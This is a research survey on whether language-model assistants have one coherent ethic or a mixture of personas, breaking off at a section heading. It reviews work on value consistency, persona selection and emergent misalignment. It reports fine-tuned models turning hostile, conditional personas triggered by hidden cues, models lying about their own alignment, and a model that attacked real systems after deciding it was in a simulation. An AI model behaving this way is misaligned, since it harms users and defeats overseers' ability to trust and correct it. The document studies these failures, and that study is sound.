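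*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) found GPT-4 especially prone to caricature when it simulated political and marginalized groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that their self-descriptions as Middle Eastern and Hispanic people were less varied than those for other ethnic groups and used more words that set the group apart.

Personas don't necessarily widen a model's range of answers either. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a model with no persona gave the same answer every time it was sampled on 10 of about 190 survey questions. With a persona in the prompt, it did so on between 6 questions (for Latin Americans) and 17 (for liberals). With modules fine-tuned for each group, it did so on between 0 and 7. The model could evidently learn to express more variety within a group than it showed when prompted.

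### A description or a voice?

A model speaking as a Quaker pacifist could explain well why she won't carry a weapon using only what a good encyclopedia entry contains, so we would expect a well-read model with a single ethic to do this. To show that it can still speak from the pacifist's outlook, the model would also have to apply that outlook to cases no entry covers, such as whether she may repair a military ambulance, and its answers would have to vary roughly as Quakers' answers do. That would be better evidence that a mixture of personas survives post-training, though skilled role play could produce the same answers.

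Predicting a person's next survey answer from their earlier ones is closer to the second kind, because the model has to extend an outlook it has seen only in part. The tuned models kept most of their accuracy on the World Values Survey, and Spectrum Tuning restored their calibration. This suggests that post-training made the mixture harder to use rather than largely destroying it.

A model's failure to express a view is just as ambiguous. Even if the model still has the outlook, it could fail because it habitually chooses one option, can't vary its answers in general, or responds to a group's label by drawing on outsiders' writing. To show that training had damaged the outlook, researchers would need the model to fail in both free text and multiple choice, under several ways of asking, and then to relearn the view about as slowly as a model that had never learned it. By that standard, the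 one-sided Llama copies had lost some of the opposing outlook but probably not most of it.

Stereotypes are the hardest failures to interpret. A mixture damaged by post-training would produce caricatures. If Wang and colleagues are right that the problem begins in the original training text, an intact mixture would produce them too. All four of the models they tested had already been post-trained, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Researchers would need to ask a base model and its post-trained assistant for the same group's view, then have members of that group judge both answers.

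## Are the assistant's moral judgments consistent with one another?

When a prompt gives an assistant no role and no information about the user, its moral choices are much more consistent than chance would produce. But they often depend on details such as which option comes first, especially when the options are closely matched. This is evidence against the model having no ethic, and against one settled ranking of values determining all its choices. It doesn't show whether the model has one ethic or one dominant persona over many, because both predict consistent choices when the model answers as the Assistant.

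### What should agree with what

If a model calls euthanasia morally acceptable, it should give the same answer when someone rewords the question or translates it into Japanese, and it should take the same side when it writes an essay on the subject. It should usually support legal euthanasia too, although a person can accept the act and still oppose legalizing it.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) measured these four kinds of agreement. The researchers used GPT-4 to write questions on topics from national parks to euthanasia. Counting versions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, there were over 8,000 questions. They also gave the controversial American questions to 165 people. Their score measures how far a model's answers to related questions lie from their common centre. It is 0 when the answers all match and about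 0.46 when a model switches completely between support and opposition.

Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so, when answering paraphrases of a question or related questions on one topic. Llama 3's average inconsistency across related questions was 0.19, compared with 0.29 for people. Its inconsistency varied widely by topic, and was 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia. People's inconsistency varied similarly.

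The comparison with people is biased in the models' favour. If a person answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the next, the score counts a complete switch. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 60 to 40 percent, its most likely answer also changes from "yes" to "no", but the score counts only a small change.

### Do base models score lower?

On these measures, base models mostly look more consistent than the assistants built from them. On related questions, the base version of Llama 3 scored 0.12 and the assistant scored 0.19, where lower scores mean more consistent answers. The base version's scores also varied less by topic, at about 0.1 for women's rights and 0.2 for euthanasia. On paraphrases, the other base models were also more consistent than their assistants, but Llama 3's base version was not.

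Moore and colleagues leave the cause open. One likely reason is that their score favors indecision, since a model that commits to an answer has more room to contradict itself. A model that gives "support" and "oppose" 50 percent each on every question scores a perfect 0. Base models come close to this even split on some surveys, as the census experiments showed. A real mixture of outlooks could also score well, because rewording a question may hardly change the average over many possible authors.

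The base models' better scores are therefore weak evidence that they have a firmer ethic. A fairer comparison would also require models to give a definite answer, which is one of Libert and colleagues' conditions for a coherent policy.

### From choices to a ranking

A model can give the same answer to every rewording of a question and still have preferences that can't be ranked in a consistent order. Suppose a clinic can afford only one of three projects, and its manager asks a model to compare them two at a time. The model prefers vaccinating children to repairing the hospice roof, repairing the roof to translating leaflets, and translating leaflets to vaccinating children.

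These preferences are intransitive, meaning they form a circle. No set of scores can represent them, because the vaccines would have to score higher than the roof, the roof higher than the leaflets, and the leaflets higher than the vaccines. They could also cost the manager money. If she starts with the vaccines and pays £50 to switch each time the model prefers another project, she will move to the leaflets, then the roof, then back to the vaccines, and will have lost £150.

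When a model's preferences contain no cycles, we can give each option a number, called its utility, so that the model chooses the option with the higher number. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such utilities in 23 chat models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked the models which of two outcomes they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled multiple answers to each question.

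The fitted model represents each outcome's utility as a bell curve with its own average and variance, to allow for some randomness. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, it predicts that the one with the higher average will be preferred 84 percent of the time.

If coin flips settled every comparison, 25 percent of triples would be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), since two of the eight possible results are. The rate for the largest models was under 1 percent. The fitted utilities also predicted unseen comparisons better as models became more capable. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60 percent of the time.

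Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels. They also stayed stable when the question came after long software logs.

The basic result holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, on religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of unseen choices on average, and never less than 88.9 percent. The paper's subtitle describes a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a good fit to stated choices may not show how a model will behave.

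Much of the order in the models' preferences may come from easy comparisons. Almost any sensible outlook ranks a kayak above an asteroid strike, so a low rate of circular preferences across a varied list doesn't show that a model is consistent on the close calls where moral outlooks differ. Mazeika and colleagues tested only chat models, so their results don't show whether post-training created the order. They suspect that more capable models have more similar utilities because their training text is similar. If so, much of the order could exist before post-training.

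Though coherent, the preferences were easy to change. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly's majority on unseen questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

### When the format supplies the preference

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that offered it.

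Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing lives differently by nationality when asked outright, and they take its forced choices to reveal values it doesn't report. Khan and colleagues think the forced format largely creates the preference. A sharper test would let the model answer "no preference" when choosing between ten American lives and one Japanese life. A model that values lives equally should still choose the ten.

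They could also disagree about position habits. Mazeika and colleagues found that even leading models sometimes pick "A" whichever option it labels. They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has no neutral answer, and they show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit much better. Averaging removes the habit from the results, but anyone who averages also assumes that the habit doesn't affect how the model will answer a user who asks once.

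Khan and colleagues also tested five models on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In a simulated hiring task, the models compared versions of a cover letter written to express opposing cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

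Their findings fit earlier work on political tests by Röttger and others (2024). According to Khan and colleagues, that work found that small changes in phrasing could shift answers by more than the differences between the preferences being measured. Moore and colleagues cite it for showing that models answer multiple-choice and open questions inconsistently, but they reply that such failures came largely from small models.

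Model size doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Khan and colleagues tested large models, including a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The tests also differed, with Moore and colleagues rewording questions and Khan and colleagues changing the layout of the answers and the surrounding task. A model may answer consistently when a question is reworded and still change its answer when the options are rearranged.

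### Rankings without averaging

Wasson and colleagues looked for rankings without first averaging over question sets or presentation orders. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. Each question paired violations of two of seven moral principles, such as avoiding physical harm, loyalty and sanctity, for 21 pairs in all. Each model answered at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which produced 60 sets of choices.

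| What the choices had to fit | Sets that fit, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90 percent of the time on every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 |

Coin flips would fit one ranking in only about one set in 400, so 36 out of 60 sets shows a good deal of order. But few models followed a ranking decisively, and GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets in the second row.

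Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of failures, in 26 of 30 cases. This overstates the disorder a little, because it counts cases where two nearly equal principles traded places. Some changes were much larger. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Mazeika and colleagues could call this indifference, since the violations in each set were roughly equally severe. But a model indifferent among those violations has no ranking of the principles for the test to detect.

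After averaging, four of the five models had nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Different companies' assistants could share a single ethic, but the agreement may be partly because models can tell a serious wrong from a mild one, since human raters had judged the physical harm more severe than the disloyalty in every set.

### Does a better option win more often?

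In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reply to the utility findings. They argue that it is easy to fit numbers to a fixed list of choices, and that coherent values should also extend to new variations on the list. For example, if a model prefers a town reopening its library over some other outcome, it should still prefer the reopening when the library also offers free evening classes.

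Claude Opus 4.6 wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, giving a "ladder" of seven versions for each outcome. People and GPT-5.5 checked the 146 ladders, and 100 were kept. The models being tested then compared every version with the same 30 statements. A ladder passed against a statement if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

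| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. The researchers set the temperature to 0, where repeated answers seldom differ, so random variation probably explains fewer of these failures than it would in ordinary use. But the test is lenient in one way, because a model that rejects all seven versions passes.

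Reasoning helped all three models, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the larger ones without it. The largest model was less coherent than the middle one, which doesn't fit the claim that coherence grows steadily with scale. Wasson and colleagues' models answered without reasoning first, so an assistant that reasons may have a steadier ranking than they found, though nobody has shown this for the moral choices they studied.

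### Is the disorder a mixture of characters?

If a model sometimes answered as one character and sometimes as another, its choices might fit several rankings better than one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports this pattern for the models and datasets it tested, including gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on the Moral Machine dataset.

The test uses a stronger condition than the absence of circular judgments. Suppose a model judges cruelty worse than theft 80 percent of the time and theft worse than rudeness 70 percent of the time. If it has one ranking and makes random errors of the same kind throughout, it should judge cruelty worse than rudeness at least 80 percent of the time. All the models broke this condition significantly often, and the paper concludes that no single ranking with such errors could explain their judgments.

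A model can break this condition and still pass Wasson and colleagues' weakest test, which checks only which option wins more than half the time. The two papers disagree more about mixtures, since a mixture fitted only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets. Part of the explanation may be that each set used a single presentation order, so a habit of choosing the first option could prevent a mixture from fitting.

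Several rankings also needn't mean several characters, because one character could change its priorities as the wording draws attention to different features of a case. To link the rankings to characters, researchers would need to show that each ranking comes with other traits. For example, the answers that rank disloyalty worst might also be more formal and more religious.

### Stated principles and particular verdicts

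A model may state a principle well and then ignore it in a particular case, though there is less evidence on this than on the other kinds of consistency. Yu and colleagues cite 2024 work that uses the term "moral hypocrisy" for the gap between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments. Wasson and colleagues cite a finding that the values models report don't predict their later judgments. Models' abstract answers also differ from their votes on the Swiss referenda.

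A model's judgment about a case can depart from its stated principle without contradicting it, because most principles allow exceptions. A model might say that patients should know their diagnosis and still approve of a doctor who stays silent because the patient asked not to be told. But if it approves equally when the patient has asked to know, its stated principle had no effect on its judgment. Varying such details, as Haas and colleagues recommend, would show whether a judgment is an exception or a contradiction.

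### Giving the Assistant one character on purpose

Developers deliberately shape some of the Assistant's values. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls the part of post-training that aims to give a model a stable personality and values "character training". Anthropic added it with Claude 3 to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

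Amanda Askell of Anthropic described the process in an interview that Lambert quotes. Researchers write down the traits they want. The model then writes questions relevant to a trait, produces several answers to each, and ranks the answers by how well they show the trait. The rest resembles constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on feedback that a model gives by following written principles. The process uses no human ratings, although researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

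Character training should strongly narrow a model's default answers. One model applying one list of traits will probably be more consistent than a crowd of contractors, and preference optimization amplifies whatever the judge consistently prefers. However, nobody has published a direct measurement of this narrowing for Claude, and Lambert says that character training was largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

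In the published experiments, which used smaller models, training on data that expresses a personality produced a more robust character than prompting for it. In one example, researchers gave versions of Llama 3.1 8B different personalities and asked each where to buy steroids. All refused, each in its own style. Training changed how the character spoke but not its answer, so a recognizable voice is poor evidence of a distinctive ethic. Lambert doubts that character training alone can prevent a model from drifting away from the Assistant persona in long, emotional conversations.

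Developers also write down the behaviour they intend. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic has a constitution. These documents give the clearest guidance when their principles agree. If a document asks a model both to be open with users and to follow the instructions of the company deploying it, the model still needs some way to decide what to do when the company wants to withhold something.

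Libert and colleagues' data-policy scenario poses this conflict. The study's two most coherent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), resolved it in opposite ways, so coherent assistants can still disagree. One scenario can't show how often they diverge, but it helps explain how models can have similar utilities over a broad list of outcomes and still give opposite advice to the same customer.

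It also doesn't show that either company's written principles caused the verdict. A developer could test that by training two copies of a model on documents that differ only in whether openness or the company's instructions take priority. If the copies then consistently gave different verdicts on conflicts that neither document mentions, that would be good evidence that a written principle can organize the Assistant's judgments.

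## Is the assistant one character among many that the model can play?

The Assistant is probably one of many characters that a post-trained model can play. Training the model on one narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it play a noticeably different character across many subjects. Researchers are less sure whether anything other than characters directs the model's behaviour, and whether heavier reinforcement learning splits the Assistant into several characters.

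### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe a persona selection model, in which a language model learns to predict text partly by learning to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in it. Post-training then brings out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, the way to predict what a chatbot will do is to ask what the Assistant would do.

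They don't claim the idea is new. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, argued in the essay "Simulators" that a language model can play many characters without being any of them. Andreas made his related argument about inferred authors the same year, and in 2023 Shanahan and co-authors proposed describing model behavior as role play. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argued in "the void" (2025) that developers had described the Assistant in so little detail that the model had to fill in much of the character.

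Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. An example increases the likelihood of characters who would probably have given its answer and reduces the likelihood of others. Post-training therefore leaves a range of possible Assistants, and a particular conversation can make some of them more likely.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, as long as their values stay consistent. On this view, the Assistant combines fragments of many speakers, so it could be a patchwork with values its developers never intended.

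### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the theory is emergent misalignment, which Betley and co-authors discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the Assistant's answer contained a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that they praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They answered only 47.4 percent of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

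Training on code alone doesn't cause this effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it didn't arise from secure code, or from insecure code framed as teaching material.

The bad behaviour is inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code and asked it 350 questions about subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice. Over ten tries per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 65 percent of the questions. The share was smaller on a single try.

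Invented numbers can illustrate how the theory explains this. Suppose a model initially assigns a 90 percent probability to the Assistant being decent and competent, 9 percent to it being careless and 1 percent to it being malicious. The decent character would write code with an unrequested security hole 1 percent of the time, the careless one 20 percent and the malicious one 50 percent. After each example, Bayes's rule multiplies each character's probability by that character's chance of writing the example, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

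| Examples seen | Decent | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 28% | 56% | 16% |
| 2 | 1% | 58% | 40% |
| 5 | Almost 0% | 8% | 92% |

A model that followed this arithmetic exactly would put nearly all its probability on a malicious character after thousands of examples and would misbehave constantly. Real models misbehave only some of the time, so the calculation is a rough guide at best. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence doesn't fully support the strict view that fine-tuning only updates such probabilities.

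The theory could easily have fitted the opposite result in this example too. Most insecure code probably comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. If the careless character had been more likely than the malicious one to write these examples, the table would have ended with a sloppy but friendly Assistant. The real data does seem to favour malice, because every answer contained a security hole and a careless programmer would sometimes get it right, but this argument was made after the result was known.

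Later experiments are therefore more valuable. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits and behaviour could transfer to the Assistant, even though the stories gave no direct evidence about it. This supports the claim that a model simulates the Assistant with much the same machinery it uses for people in stories. It also suggests that the Assistant's traits can change without any training examples of the Assistant's behaviour.

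### Which traits move together?

Emergent misalignment passes the test of linked generalization, since training on code changed the models' medical advice. That alone doesn't favour a persona over a unified ethic. A single principle against harming people could lead a model both to write secure code and to give safe medical advice, and training that weakened the principle would make both worse.

Training can link behaviours that no moral principle connects. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became more likely to give misaligned answers on other subjects, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. A character could explain the link, because someone who professes to love out-of-tune recorders may be trying to provoke. Tan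 and colleagues suggest that the model infers malign intent from the answers, even though none of them is harmful.

Marks and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When the prompt said that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like the evil Terminator. The date helps identify the character but has no bearing on whether killing people is wrong.

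These results support the idea of a character whose traits are linked, but they don't show a reasoned ethic, or what Haas and colleagues call moral competence. Nobody gave these models an argument for cruelty. Their conduct changed because the training examples suited a different kind of character. A character can respond to reasons within a conversation, but training on examples about recorder music shouldn't change an ethic based on those reasons.

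### Permission in the training prompt

If a user asks for insecure code, a decent assistant may write it as readily as a malicious one would, so the answer is weak evidence of which character the model is playing. Suppose that in the invented example the request raises the decent character's chance of writing insecure code from 1 to 50 percent, the same as the malicious character's. The decent character would then remain 90 times as likely as the malicious one, however many examples the model saw. The theory therefore predicts that permission in the prompt should prevent most of the harm, as the teaching version of the insecure code suggests.

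Researchers have turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" at the start of every training example and left it out during testing. This substantially reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, from examples of cheating on tasks, and from the unpopular tastes, though the models still learned the narrow habits. A control prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors gave no protection, so the meaning of the prompt mattered.

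In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed training prompts to request code that works only on the test cases provided. In four settings, models learned less of a bad behaviour when the training prompts asked for it. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training were more effective at reducing what the models learned.

However, Tan and colleagues explain the technique without mentioning characters. If a prompt already makes a behaviour likely, training on examples of that behaviour changes the model less in general. In their simplest experiment, which has no moral content, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English and often in capitals. The persona theory can explain this as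 the Assistant following an instruction, but the result doesn't favour the theory over the simpler explanation.

Presenting bad behavior as permitted during training also prevents less hostility than the usual tests suggest. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code framed as teaching material gave hostile answers when a test prompt said the task was for educational purposes. Training on this code had previously seemed harmless.

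Diluting the bad examples produced the same pattern. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, and with that same prompt it was 22.3 percent even for a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code. Further training on as many as 10,000 helpful conversations could produce models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts contained cues from coding.

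Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models can learn "conditional personas" that appear only when a prompt contains some cue. This fits the theory's claim that the conversation helps to select a character. But prompts that resembled an inoculation prompt and meant the opposite could also trigger hostile answers. If the character depended only on the meaning of the text, opposite instructions should count as opposite evidence, so some of this behaviour appears to depend on the form of the prompt.

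The results also limit what we can infer from a model's good default behavior. If training on 10,000 friendly conversations can hide a hostile character that still appears in response to a formatting request, ordinary post-training could hide others that appear only in response to cues nobody has tested.

### Does the new character hold together?

Weckauff and colleagues tested whether emergently misaligned models' self-descriptions match their behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad answers, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled. They repeated the question 150 times.

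| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Models in the first row have what Weckauff and colleagues call a coherent persona. The others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97 percent of the time if its own answer was harmless and 14 percent of the time if its own answer was harmful.

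A dishonest character would also deny being malicious, so these denials could belong to a consistent persona. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some training data strengthens the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description. In their preliminary measurements of activations, the directions for the two kinds of trait were nearly unrelated, which fits this explanation. Either way, the persona theory doesn't predict which kinds of data will produce a matching self-description. An interviewer who asked these models about their values would be misled about half of the models.

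*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can also erode a model's ability to tell personas apart. After such training, models answering questionnaires in character chose extreme ratings more often, and the same character's answers varied more between attempts. In Qwen3-235B, the differences between personas also lay along fewer dimensions inside the network than before. These results resemble one dominant persona over a damaged mixture of others. If fine-tuning had only switched the model from one intact character to another, the model should still play a third as well as before.

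### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI system does. On one extreme view, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Its proponents often draw the model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Such a model could override the character, as an actor playing Hamlet could make him demand higher pay for actors. The model's psychology, unlike the actor's, need not be recognizable to people.

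At the other extreme, the model resembles an operating system running a simulation. The characters in the simulation have goals, but the simulator has none of its own and doesn't favour one character's goals over another's.

In one intermediate view, post-training might teach the model a simple mechanism for choosing between characters, which Marks and colleagues call a router. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, the system deceives users even though neither character lies.

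A different character might also be playing the Assistant, perhaps with motives of its own. Or the model might be telling a story about an AI system that is helpful at first and later becomes corrupted. The Assistant in that story wouldn't be planning anything, so studying its current traits wouldn't reveal how the story ends.

Marks and colleagues are uncertain which of these positions is right, but they give reasons to expect goal-directed behaviour to come largely from the characters. Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess without human games. But a language model can already simulate people pursuing goals, and post-training mostly rewards behaviour that a helpful person could show. Adapting that ability is probably easier than building a new one. In *Persona selection model*, a short public summary, Anthropic adds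 that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

However, how much post-training adds to a model is poorly understood. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn the skills for difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

### Evidence outside the Assistant's voice

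If a post-trained model had its own aims, they might show when it isn't writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues usually see no sign of such aims. When they removed the usual chat formatting from a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook, as a base model might.

The model's preferences sometimes show even when it writes as someone other than the assistant. In one experiment, a user's message offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with the sides of the coin swapped, the model generally favoured whichever result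 led to the task it preferred. Its base model gave each side a probability near 50 percent.

This result could arise because the model has aims of its own, because it is a neutral simulator in which some of the Assistant's traits have leaked into other voices, or because it has learned to continue stories in which events go the Assistant's way. It is some evidence that the Assistant's preferences affect text outside the Assistant's turn, but weak evidence of a reasoned ethic, because objecting to poisoning a city is not a reason to expect a coin to land heads.

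Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that seems unlike any character. Language models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then corrected itself. Some strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests. They favour the explanation that the model is trying to portray the Assistant and failing, like a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C and so has a scientist in the novel say it does.

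Explaining an error as a bad portrayal of the character is plausible for arithmetic mistakes, but it makes the theory that the model is playing a character harder to refute, since a defender can explain almost any strange output that way. Marks and colleagues say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a hidden message in a novel's dialogue, would count against the theory. But it isn't clear how a researcher would tell a single output of that kind from an ordinary failure to portray the character.

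### Does heavier reinforcement learning weaken the theory?

Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would create more opportunities for behaviour that doesn't come from any character. They have the impression that the theory predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they offer no measurement. Training could also change the Assistant gradually until it resembled nobody in the pretraining text. It would still be a character in some sense, but knowledge of people and fiction would help less in predicting its behaviour.

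Jan Betley, whose group discovered emergent misalignment, argues in *RL creates split personas* that reinforcement learning produces several characters instead of one. Training on a coding exercise that rewards cheating teaches the model both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in exercises like this one. Other exercises that reward honesty cancel the general lesson but leave much of the narrow one. The model ends up adopting whichever persona and beliefs are most likely to earn the reward in a given setting.

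Betley's example comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5, a model that attacked real systems during hacking evaluations. The model noted that its action would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Betley suggests that training had never penalized this belief and had sometimes rewarded it. The model might judge correctly whether a setting was real if someone asked it.

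He presents no new experiments and says the account is far from proven. A rival explanation is that one persona has learned to work out what its grader wants and provide it. Betley replies that this doesn't fit behaviour triggered by an arbitrary cue. If training taught a model to answer with a single token whenever a prompt contained the word "banana", the model wouldn't need to imagine a grader who liked such answers. He accepts that each explanation could be right about different kinds of misbehaviour.

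Split personas make the persona selection model less useful for predicting moral behavior, because observing the Assistant in ordinary conversation would reveal little about the character the language model plays in a difficult coding task. They are still consistent with the persona selection model, which already allows the Assistant to vary with context.

### Whose ethic would it be?

Suppose an assistant keeps patients' secrets in every ordinary conversation and gives connected reasons for doing so. Whether this reflects a single ethic or one dominant persona among many depends on what directs the model.

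| What directs the model | What the Assistant's ethic amounts to |
|---|---|
| Only the characters it simulates | Real dispositions of one character, which the model lacks when it simulates others |
| A router that chooses characters | Dispositions of one character, with no say over when it appears |
| Another character playing the Assistant | A part, which the player may distort |
| Aims of the model's own | A mask, which lasts while it serves those aims |

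If the model is a neutral simulator, the Assistant can have an ethic even though the model has none. A hospital using the model could rely on that ethic while the Assistant was speaking, but it would have to guard against prompts that bring out another character. If a router switches between characters, the Assistant might remain scrupulous while another character, which training had rewarded for speed, handled the billing records.

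If the model has aims of its own, good conduct in ordinary conversations is much weaker evidence. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that training the persona would then not be enough, because something else would be driving the behaviour.

A fully unified ethic would have to govern the model's choice of character as well as its conduct in every character. The coin experiment hints that some of the Assistant's preferences do both, at least when a task is very harmful, but the cues that turn a polite model hostile suggest that many of the Assistant's other dispositions don't.

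## Where does the assistant sit among the model's internal representations of characters?

In the open models researchers have mapped, the Assistant sits at one end of the main dimension along which characters differ, close to reviewers and consultants and far from bards and ghosts. Emotional and philosophical conversations can move a model away from that end. Its moral judgments then seem to depend partly on which character takes over. In the most relevant test so far, changing the character changed the model's judgments on contested issues but not its judgments of ordinary wrongs.

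### How to find a direction for a character

For each token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Texts that differ in topic, tone or speaker tend to occupy different places in that space.

To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect some answers in which the model shows the trait and some in which it doesn't. They average the model's activations over each set and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose the activations for each answer were only two numbers. Three sarcastic answers have activations (4, 5), (5, 7) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6). Three earnest ones have (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference, (3, 4), is the direction for sarcasm. Its length is 5, so a step of length 1 along it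 is (0.6, 0.8).

A new answer's score along this direction, called its projection, is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The sarcastic average scores 7.8 and the earnest average scores 2.8. An answer at (4, 3) scores 4.8, two-fifths of the way from the earnest average to the sarcastic one. Researchers steer the model by adding steps along the direction while the model writes. Two steps would move this answer to (5.2, 4.6), raising its score to 6.8, and should make the text more sarcastic.

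The subtraction picks up anything that differs between the two sets. If the sarcastic answers were also shorter, the direction would partly measure length. Steering can check for this, because adding a direction that mostly measured length would make the answers shorter without making them sarcastic.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the directions (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96.

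### Persona vectors and persona features

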